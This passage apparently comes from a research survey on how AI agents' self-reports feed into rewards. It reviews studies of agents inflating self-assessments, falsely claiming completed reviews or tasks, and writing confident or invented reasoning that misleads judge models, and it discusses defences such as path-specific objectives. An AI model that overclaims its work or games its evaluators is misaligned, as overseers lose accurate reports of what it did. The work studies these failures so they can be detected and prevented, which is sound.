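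In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action and reads it when choosing the action. During part of training, a positive assessment also adds 0.1 to the reward, a neutral one adds nothing and a negative one subtracts 0.1.

```
assessment --> assessment reward --> total reward
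assessment ··> action --> outcome --> total reward
```

The upper path is a report path, and the lower one resembles the coding agent's note to itself, which only helps if it is informative. The total reward for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{env}}(\tau) + \lambda \sum_t r_t,$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, $r_t$ is the reward for the assessment at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that changes during training.

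When $\lambda=1$, an agent that calls each of 20 steps good earns a reward of 2 even if it fails, while an agent that succeeds and calls every step neutral earns 1. Extra steps also increase the reward, as long as the agent calls them good.

The training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the incentive to inflate grades. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If all of them fail, they all get the same environment reward, so the update favors the attempt with the highest self-assigned grade.

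The method does not check individual assessments against what happened. Its protection against misreporting comes from the environment reward and from a schedule for $\lambda$, the weight on the self-reward. This weight stays at 0 for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns toward 0 by step 80. Wang and colleagues delay the self-reward because an untrained agent's assessments are poor, and remove it at the end because keeping it would pull the agent away from the real task.

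This raised success rates on two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the environment reward alone succeeded 86.7% of the time. Having the model write assessments without rewarding it for them raised the success rate to 91.4%, and rewarding it for them raised the rate to 96.9%. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so most of the gain there came from unrewarded assessments.

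The success rates come from the environment, so the agent didn't produce them by praising itself. But they don't measure how truthful its assessments were. An agent can become better at shopping and more flattering about its progress during the same 40 steps. After the schedule closes the report path, only their usefulness to the agent still shapes the assessments. I wouldn't show a judge these assessments as evidence of what the agent had done.

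### An agent that diagnoses its own errors

In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees whether each attempt succeeded and lists its errors, giving the type of each error, the step where it happened and an exact quotation from that step. The listed errors lower the reward for the steps at fault.

```
actions --> outcome --> reward
actions --> log ··> diagnosis --> quote check --> penalty --> reward
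```

An agent trained on this reward in the ordinary way would learn to report no errors. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by excluding the text of the diagnosis from the update. The penalty still changes how likely the agent is to take each action, but it does not directly reinforce the wording that reduced the penalty.

Three further checks limit the damage from a bad diagnosis. First, software confirms that each quotation appears in the cited step. Second, a statistical fit to real outcomes sets the penalty for each type of error, so a type that isn't correlated with failure carries no penalty. Third, the total penalty is always smaller than the gap in reward between success and failure, so a failed attempt whose diagnosis lists no errors can't outscore a successful one, whereas it could if the agent were rewarded for praising its steps.

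The quotation check can reject a reported error if the agent made up the quotation, but it can't catch a real error that the diagnosis leaves out, because there is no quotation to check. The main protection against omissions is therefore the missing update.

That protection is incomplete because the same network chooses the actions and writes the diagnoses. Training that changes the actions can also change the diagnoses, and it can favor errors that the diagnoser tends to miss. Whether the diagnoses stay accurate depends partly on their stability, meaning that they are unlikely to go wrong when there is no incentive for them to do so.

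The diagnoses were informative in the experiments. In failed attempts, the method's penalties ranked the decisive error, as marked by a separate language model, higher than chance would (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.494, against 0.266). The diagnoses also gave the algorithm something to learn from when every attempt in a group of attempts at the same task had the same outcome, as happened in 59–64% of groups in preliminary ALFWorld runs.

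A fairer test of what the penalties add compares the full method with two models that had also learned to write diagnoses but whose rewards ignored them. With a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the full method beat the better of the two by 10.4 percentage points. On question answering with a search tool, it trailed both, by 1.9 and 2.7 points.

### An evaluator that opens the files

A third approach keeps the network's weights fixed and changes its instructions. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in several roles. An actor does the task, an evaluator inspects the result, and an editor revises the actor's and evaluator's instructions. The evaluator's findings determine which output the system submits and help determine which instructions it keeps, so they work as an internal reward even though there is no reinforcement learning.

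```
actor's instructions --> files and saved state --> findings --> instructions kept
actor's instructions --> response --> findings
```

The evaluator has tools for checking the work. In one example, the task is to build a budget workbook. The first checks cover only labels and headers, which can be correct even in an unfinished workbook. A revised evaluator reads the expense and revenue cells, which are enough to recompute the totals. The actor's own account can still influence the findings through the lower path, but the evaluator now checks statements about the totals against the cells.

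An evaluator that can rewrite its own checks might make them easier. To guard against this, a reviewer with fixed instructions compares the findings of the old and new evaluators on the same outputs. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its findings regardless of which set it sees first. Similarly, the actor keeps its new instructions only if the output it just produced with them wins its comparisons.

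On AutomationBench, which grades 600 office workflows by checking the saved state of the applications, the base model passed 22.3% of tasks and the full method passed 37.0%. Without active inspection, the method passed 34.3%. A reference method that could see the benchmark's own scores passed 42.6%, although it also searched for better instructions in a different way.

The evaluator is only partly independent because the same model fills every role. If the actor misunderstands what the user meant by after-tax revenue, the evaluator may share the misunderstanding and accept an incorrect number even after opening the right cell.

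## Judges that read the agent's closing message

Many language models that judge agents read a record of the task and never open the files. The record often includes the agent's own account of the task. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges for web agents, describes a judge that receives the agent's thoughts and actions along with the final state of the browser.

The graph for such a judge contains a report path but doesn't show how strong it is. To measure the strength, one can hold a failed piece of work fixed, change only the report, and see how much more often the judge accepts it:

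$$s = P(\text{accept} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{report}=\text{"done"})) - P(\text{accept} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{report}=\text{"not done"})).$$

If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, $s$ is what the agent gains on average by lying about a failure. The credulous judge in the coding example has $s=1$, and a judge that ignores the text has $s=0$. The amount of false reporting a judge faces also depends on how often agents fail and what they write after failing.

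### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five long but feasible reviews. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. Nothing was broken or missing, and the files for each review fit within every model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

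Twelve models attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code. The researchers counted a file as read if tools used by the agent or its subagents had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

A language model then compared each final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading unless the agent admits the gap. The share of misleading runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

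The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Readers of these reports at least know that more review is needed.

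Delegating work to subagents improved the reviews more than the reports. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring delegation raised the share of runs that covered every file. But of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% is therefore not a rate for ordinary work.

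*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies claims about results rather than effort. A *false success* is a failed task that the agent reports as completed. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checks whether the final database is correct. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed conversations by their wording, and human reviewers who checked 200 of them agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps and write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so their reports don't need to be sorted.

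| Setting | Form of the report | Failures studied | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (tau2-bench) | closing message | 393 | 45% |
| Retail (tau2-bench) | closing message | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom (tau2-bench) | closing message | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | status field | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can check the system state independently of the agent, so a false claim of success would probably be exposed during the conversation. This may be why agents rarely made one. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain where the user can do this and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

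The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". Two other designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times they filled in the status field, whether or not the task had worked, so the field is as uninformative as the report of the coding agent that always writes "done".

### What judges do without the closing message

Advani tested five judge models on about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, asking each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was. The measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

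| Judge | Full conversation | Without closing message | Without any agent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 |

Removing the closing message raised the average AUROC by about 0.03, and removing all of the agent's prose raised it by about 0.02. With some 200 conversations, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so these gains may be noise. The closing message may have misled the judges a little, but even without it they were barely better than guessing. Checklists, turn-by-turn instructions, and a full specification of the task with the expected actions didn't help, and no set-up exceeded 0.65.

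The judges did not lack information. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labeled closing messages, reached about 0.83 on tasks it had never seen. False claims of success evidently differ in wording from true ones, and the judges weren't using the difference. (An agent trained against such a classifier could presumably learn to remove it.)

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. The agent failed the task in both cases, so an ideal judge would reject both. The judges gave the honest failures higher failure scores, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, where equal treatment would give 0.5. If these scores were used as rewards, an agent would receive less reward for an honest failure than for a false success.

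Advani attributes the gap to confident language, but that can't fully explain it, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the set-ups with no closing message and those with no agent prose at all. Something else in the records must distinguish honest failures. For example, an agent that gives up may transfer the customer to a human, and that tool call stays in the record after the agent's words are removed.

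A small test in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring $s$. Advani had a language model rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each reversed its verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that contained explicit signs of failure. This suggests an $s$ of about 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.39. A lie would then earn about a quarter of the reward it would earn from a judge that believes every claim of success.

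### A randomized message beside a code patch

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a larger experiment with a placebo. Each judge decided whether a patch, a set of code changes, resolved a reported issue. Hidden tests had already determined whether it did. For 21 agents and 100 issues, each judge assessed the same patch three times in random order: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue.

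Judges did not accept more failed patches when they read the agent's own message, although Li had predicted that they would. The table gives the changes in percentage points, based on about 820 failed patches per judge.

| Judge | Own message compared with none (95% interval) | Own message compared with an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 (−4.16 to +0.99) | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 (−2.84 to +1.67) | +0.24 |
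| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 (−1.83 to +3.51) | +0.73 |

Acceptance of working patches also changed by less than half a point. The intervals rule out a large average effect but not one of a point or two. The effect on Gemini may have varied between agents, from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 11, but Li treats this result as exploratory because the groups are small and the study made many comparisons.

Li also twice had the judges assess the patches alone. The judges changed their verdict on 8% to 12% of the patches, even though the input was identical. Advani's rewriting test had no such control, so some of its 11 reversals might have happened without the rewriting, although its judges ran with randomness turned down.

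Li's experiment is much stronger than the rewriting test, but it doesn't measure $s$. It compares having a closing message with having none, whereas $s$ compares a claim of success with an admission of failure. An agent that submits a patch has already implied that the job is done, so a closing message that repeats this may add little. Measuring $s$ would require showing judges the same patch with an honest "this doesn't work yet". If judges then rejected more patches, agents would have a reason to leave out the admission, even though their usual closing messages gain them nothing.

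### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) looks at the reasoning that agents write between actions. The researchers took 800 records of agents working on websites and had a language model rewrite the reasoning at every step. Nine models that can read both images and text judged the records. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in a verdict came from the rewritten reasoning.

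Some rewrites changed only the style, for instance by sounding more confident. Others added false content, such as progress that hadn't happened or website problems that didn't exist. Invented progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 points to the share of failed attempts that two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, accepted. Confident style alone added 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting the screenshots, such as o4-mini, were harder to mislead.

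The judges had the evidence to reject these claims. In one case the agent picked the wrong date in a calendar, and the judge accepted a claim in the rewritten reasoning that the agent had picked the right one, although the recorded action contradicted it. Replacing the screenshots with written captions reduced the effect on GPT-4o from 27.3 to 17.5 points, so trouble reading images explains only part of the effect.

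Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress but did not eliminate it. The effect fell from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

In a smaller trial, two agents wrote their own reasoning. Both used the same model, but one was told to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often on 50 web tasks, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. An instruction about tone was enough to produce this gap, without any step-by-step rewriting of the reasoning.

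### Why the measurements disagree

The texts in these experiments differ in purpose. Li used messages that agents had written in ordinary work, while *Gaming the Judge* used text written to make failures look like successes. Advani's rewrites also asserted something false. A judge can accept an invented claim even if ordinary summaries don't affect its verdicts. But persuasive text doesn't always work. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which giving the same persuasive but irrelevant reply to every question won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while more carefully structured attacks did far better.

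The judges also had different evidence. Li gave the judge a short patch and one message. A web judge gets dozens of screenshots, and only the agent's reasoning explains what each click was for. A judge of code may behave more like the web judges when it is given the whole record. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined models that score a coding agent's work without running it, and found that they relied heavily on the agent's thoughts, more than on the final patch. In one example, a model scored an incorrect attempt as correct while attending most to the agent's thoughts.

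If the record clearly shows success, a judge may not need the agent's account. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested agents that work in repeated cycles. On one task, a separate judge could compare the work directly with a specification. It accepted every cycle that satisfied the specification and rejected every unproductive one. When the agent judged its own work, it accepted everything, as the self-grading experiments would lead one to expect. In an earlier version of the test, part of the separate judge's input was cut off, and the judge then accepted some unproductive work.

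A judge shown more of the record may not use it. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), all the judges saw every step of an agent's work, but some were asked to assess only the outcome and others to assess the process. When a fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, the judges assessing the process caught it 31 percentage points more often (95% interval 24 to 38). Advani's judges were asked to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and most of their instructions didn't tell them to compare each claim with the tool output. Even a checklist telling them to inspect the tool results didn't help, so better questions may not be enough for weaker judges.

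What an agent writes can also lead a judge to reject its work. Li had judges read customer-service conversations from the older tau-bench, where the agent's instructions forbid sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule constantly, but the database check doesn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It therefore scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude on the retail tasks, whereas the database check put GPT-4o 9.0 points below.

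### When agents train against the judge

All these experiments measure how judges respond to a fixed set of texts. Training changes the texts, so how today's average summary affects judges matters less than how they respond to the highest-reward summary the agent can find.

Even a modest $s$ may be enough for training to start reinforcing false claims. The previous section measured this reinforcement by the covariance between false claims and reward. For a judge of strength $s$ and an agent that writes "done" after a failure with probability $b$, the covariance across failed runs is $s\,b(1-b)$. Suppose $b=0.53$, about the share of incomplete reviews in which Smyth and colleagues' agents claimed to be finished, and $s=0.24$, from Advani's rewriting test. The covariance is then about 0.06, six times the figure for an agent that makes false claims only 1% of the time to a fully credulous judge.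 The two inputs come from different tasks, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows that current agents misreport often enough for even a weak effect of the report on reward to matter.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model rewarded by a judge that scored its answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. As training went on, the answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each requirement. Also removing credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading lowered the scores only slightly more, so most of the correction came from the new instructions.

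Those instructions worked on answers from a model that had trained against the old judge. A model that trained against the new judge might learn to write passages that are easy to quote but wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a related case in which an automatic optimizer revised a system to raise its score from a judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the optimizer imitated wording that the judge scored highly, but the work did not improve to match. Nothing in the optimizer's history had pointed it to this weakness. In the same project, the researchers spent six rounds refining a code-quality judge's instructions against expert labels from 54 repositories, but did not fix the judge.

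A skeptical judge that can't check facts may give the agent more reason to fabricate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models to change the beliefs of a simulated reader and rewarded them only for the size of the change. With a stubborn reader, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other, partly because the models invented facts. At step 100, they used false information 73% of the time when training against a neutral reader and almost always when training against a stubborn one.

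Judges differ greatly in how reliable they remain when a model is trained on their rewards. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained a model to operate desktop applications, using rewards from one of several judges. A program also passed or failed each attempt by checking the result against fixed rules. The table shows how much the judge's and the program's pass rates each rose over 75 training steps, in percentage points averaged over three applications.

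| Judge that set the reward | Rise in passes by that judge | Rise in passes by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Someone who saw only the judges' scores would pick the model trained with CUAJudge, although training with SeekJudge produced almost twice as much real improvement. These figures cover everything that the judge accepts and the rules reject, including misleading actions, so they don't isolate the effect of the agent's words. But they show that the same training can lead an agent to exploit one judge heavily and another only slightly.

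Claims of success can also appear in text that doesn't look like a report. Yang and colleagues describe a model from the Qwen-AgentWorld project that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. A judge that excluded closing messages but trusted tool output would have missed this.

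The evidence is less clear on whether training on judges' verdicts caused the overclaiming that agents show today. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

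Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require the judge to have been fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would have earned the same reward. A model could have learned to make the claim, and the difference would show only on longer tasks where the work takes a lot of effort. A high rate of overclaiming therefore does not prove that the training had a report path. Their study did not test either explanation.

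### What hiding the report changes

Hiding an agent's words from the judge removes the effect measured in *Gaming the Judge*, because the agent can't use them to mislead the judge, but it also removes information. Without the original, unaltered reasoning, the judges in that study recognized fewer real successes, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini, probably because they couldn't tell what some actions were for. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that its remedies mostly made the judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from false.

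How much a judge loses without the agent's explanation depends on what other evidence it receives. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a baseline judge that by default receives the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the task, but none of its reasoning. With that many screenshots, the agent may have less to explain.

Hiding the report doesn't make a judge accurate, either. Li's main study covered 35 versions of a coding agent, and its judges saw only the issue and the patch. The median share of failed patches that they accepted was 66% for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. (The hidden tests may have been wrong about some of these patches. A separate model that saw the developers' own solution disputed 23% of the test failures that most judges had accepted.)

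The judges also accepted more bad patches from agents that solved more issues overall. When Li compared agents that had failed on the same issues, the average rank correlation was 0.82. The pattern recurred across eight versions of a different coding agent, with a correlation of 0.94. A stronger agent's failures may look more like working code. If so, an agent could learn during training to exploit such a judge through the patch alone, without any report.

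A judge that can run its own checks depends less on the agent's account. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a separate critic access to the agent's working environment, where it could run the code. The agent then revised its work using the critic's findings. This raised the average share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

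Some critics planned their checks from the task alone, while others also used the agent's assumptions and claims. Using these lowered the gain from having a critic by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 2.2 points in the fourth. Giving the critic the full record of the agent's steps, instead of only the changes it made, added about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench but had mixed effects on SWE-bench. Both choices had a smaller effect than having a critic at all. The critics gave advice and did not set rewards, so the experiment doesn't test how well they would work if agents were trained against them.

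A checker can also compare the report with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this for each claim in a coding agent's report. They guided it with the kinds of false claim they had found in real conversations, where 69% of those false claims overstated the task's success. On 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on a measure that combines missed false claims and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same record and asked only to find unfaithful claims.

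## Taking the report out of the objective

A more careful judge reduces what an agent gains from a false report. But as long as the report counts toward the reward, the agent can learn wording that gets past the judge. Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that an agent earns nothing for effects that pass through a chosen variable. They were thinking of variables such as a user's political beliefs, but the same approach can apply to a self-report.

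### Delicate variables and stable ones

The method protects *delicate* variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why a reward can be hard to write. There may be no ethical ranking of the variable's values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The agent may be able to disable the reward, for instance by altering the hardware that computes it. The law may forbid such a reward, as it does for moving a market price. Or the variable may be something the agent should leave alone, such as a performance measure that another agent relies on.

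A self-report is easy to manipulate because the agent chooses every word. Rewarding truthful reports is hard when the judge can't check the work. A manager may also rely on the report as a performance measure.

Removing the incentive to manipulate a variable makes it safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also mention software that makes users type "Delete my repo" before it deletes their files, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion.

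### The path-specific objective

A *path-specific effect*, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001, is the effect of one variable on another through chosen causal paths only. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test scores both directly and through attendance. The effect through attendance is how much scores would change if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed to what an online lecture would have produced. The direct effect is how much scores would change if the lecture went online but attendance stayed the same.

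A path-specific objective rewards the direct kind of effect. Let $Z$ be the delicate variables, $a$ the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy for later decisions and $\varepsilon$ the values of all the noise variables. The objective for $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) \;-\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}(\varepsilon).$$

To compute the first term, we work out the values $Z_{\bar a}$ that the delicate variables would have taken under the default action. We then let the agent take action $a$ and let everything else respond, but use $Z_{\bar a}$ wherever something depends on $Z$. The second term, the reward for the default action, is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

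The definition of a control incentive uses the same kind of mixed scenario to test for the incentive, but here training maximizes the reward in that scenario. The objective removes every arrow in the causal graph that leads into the delicate variables from the agent's action or from anything the action affects. No path then runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$. The agent's actions still change $Z$ in the real environment, and it can still see and respond to those changes.

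### Choosing a default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The last column applies them to a coding agent.

| Default | How designers compute it | Example for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how the variable would develop under a trusted policy | The report a reference agent would write after its own attempt |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the variable normally changes | "Done" with its usual frequency |
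| Fixed state | Keep the variable's current value | The text already there, or a blank |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. In all three, the default must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly. The reference agent in the table therefore reports on its own attempt. If it described the real agent's work, the real agent's effort would change the default.

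Several older proposals fit this scheme. One is a fixed-state default that rewards a recommender for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's original opinions. Another is decoupled approval, a policy baseline that a later section covers.

In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) points out that designers need to know either how the agent models its influence or how the variable would develop without that influence. Such data may be hard to get for a user's tastes. A default report is easier to get, since another language model can write one.

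### An agent that pushes a person into a river

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns only 1 because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short way.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then earns 10. The paper also keeps a second score to measure what the designers want. This score subtracts 11 for pushing, so the agent gets −1.

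The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it is rewarded as if the person stayed in their current position. Pushing the person would achieve nothing in that scenario because they would still be blocking the way. The agent therefore takes the long way and gets 1 on both scores.

The experimenters then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. This changed the current value, and the agent then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the second score. After an accident, taking the short way was better than going the long way, which would have left the agent with −10 instead of −1.

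The same adaptation is less attractive for reports. Suppose an agent keeps a progress file, and the default is the file's current contents. If a false "done" is entered by accident, the objective gives the agent no reason to correct it, and the agent may rely on the manager's mistaken belief.

### Recommendations that narrow a user's tastes

The larger experiment simulates a service that recommends articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network chooses what to show and receives a reward of 1 per click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. There are 20 such networks, each learning to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best-scoring ones replace the worst. This selection favors networks that make their users more predictable.

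Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because building loyalty through good service is legitimate. They changed only the score used for selection. The fixed-state version scored each network as if users still had their original tastes. The policy baseline used the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline made each user's favorite topic slightly more popular at each step.

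All three versions reduced the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate recommendations changed them more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. Preferences are an unstable variable, so removing the incentive to influence them doesn't protect them.

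### Two deception games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method on agents that can mislead another player.

In the first game, a sender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and a second player sees its move and attacks only if it retreats. The sender gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if its move suits its type, which means defending when strong and retreating when weak. An honest sender averages $0.9\cdot 3 + 0.1\cdot 1 = 2.8$, while one that always defends averages $0.9\cdot 3 + 0.1\cdot 2 = 2.9$, so ordinary training teaches the sender to bluff by defending even when it is weak.

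The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the sender's action to the other player's decision. The sender is then rewarded only for choosing the action that suits its type, so it retreats when it is weak. But this honesty depends on the payoffs. If weak senders also preferred to defend, the path-specific agent would always defend, and the other player would be misinformed just as often as before. Under the paper's definition, that wouldn't be deception, because misleading the other player would no longer be one of the sender's reasons for defending.

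In the second game, the sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message, and a receiver bets on the number. The sender normally gains when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it gains more from one particular wrong bet. All of the sender's reward comes through the receiver's bet, so cutting that path makes every policy equally good. The sender then learns nothing, and the receiver gets no information.

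The researchers compared this with *shielding*, which adopts a candidate policy only if it passes a check for deception. A policy fails if, in some situation, the sender intentionally influences the receiver's decision while the receiver believes something false that the sender doesn't believe. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, so it outperformed the path-specific objective in the second. But it needed a safe policy to start from, and it tested every possible situation, which is easy only in a game this small. It also required knowing which beliefs were false, which for a work report means knowing whether the work succeeded.

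### The coding agent with its report held fixed

As before, the coding agent fixes the bug with probability 0.7 at a cost of 0.1, or with probability 0.4 at no cost.

Suppose the judge gives 1 for "done" and has no other evidence. With the report held at its default, the reward is the same whatever the agent does, and only the penalty for effort differs. Full effort is worth −0.1 and low effort 0, so the agent chooses low effort and the code works 40% of the time, which is as bad as when the agent lied to the credulous judge. The agent no longer gains by lying, but it has no incentive to work either, like the sender in the second game.

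If the judge also gives 1 when the code passes the test, full effort is worth $0.69-0.1=0.59$ and low effort 0.48, so the agent chooses full effort and the code works 70% of the time. The report's wording still doesn't affect the objective, so the agent has no incentive to report truthfully. The judge doesn't need the report, but a user who reads it may still be misled.

A similar cut can work when a manager assigns the next job based on the report. *MONA* removes causal paths that run through later time steps, instead of paths through a chosen variable. Its agents have a control incentive on the current state and on the immediate reward and approval that follow from it, but not on later states or rewards. The coding agent would then gain nothing from winning the next job, but it could still gain from how it worded the report if the person giving approval read it.

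### Cutting only the choice of wording

Holding the whole report fixed removes two influences on it. The agent can no longer profit from choosing false words, but it also loses the legitimate reward it would get when good work leads to a good report. One can instead cut only the first influence by having a fixed reporter describe the actual result to the judge:

```
effort --> outcome --> reporter's text --> reward
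effort --> cost
outcome ··> wording --> agent's own report
```

If the reporter is always right, full effort is worth $0.7-0.1=0.6$ and low effort 0.4, the same as when the judge tested the code.

The reporter doesn't have to be perfect. Let it write "done" with probability $r_1$ after a success and $r_0$ after a failure. The agent's net reward is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0 - c$, and full effort wins when

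$$0.3\,(r_1 - r_0) > 0.1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_1 - r_0 > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A reporter that recognizes 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes easily meets this condition. One that writes "done" every time has a gap of zero and gives the agent no reason to work.

The agent can also write the report itself, using its current habits, if training doesn't update the wording. The earlier method in which an agent diagnoses its own errors does something similar by leaving the text of the diagnosis out of the update. If an agent writes "done" after every success and after 53% of failures, the gap between the two rates is 0.47, and full effort still scores higher than low effort, 0.759 to 0.718. If it claimed success after more than two thirds of its failures, low effort would score higher.

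### When a default report is necessary

In the examples with the report held fixed, the judge added the reward for the report to any other rewards. Any default report therefore changes the total reward of every option by the same amount, so the designers can drop the report's term without choosing a default.

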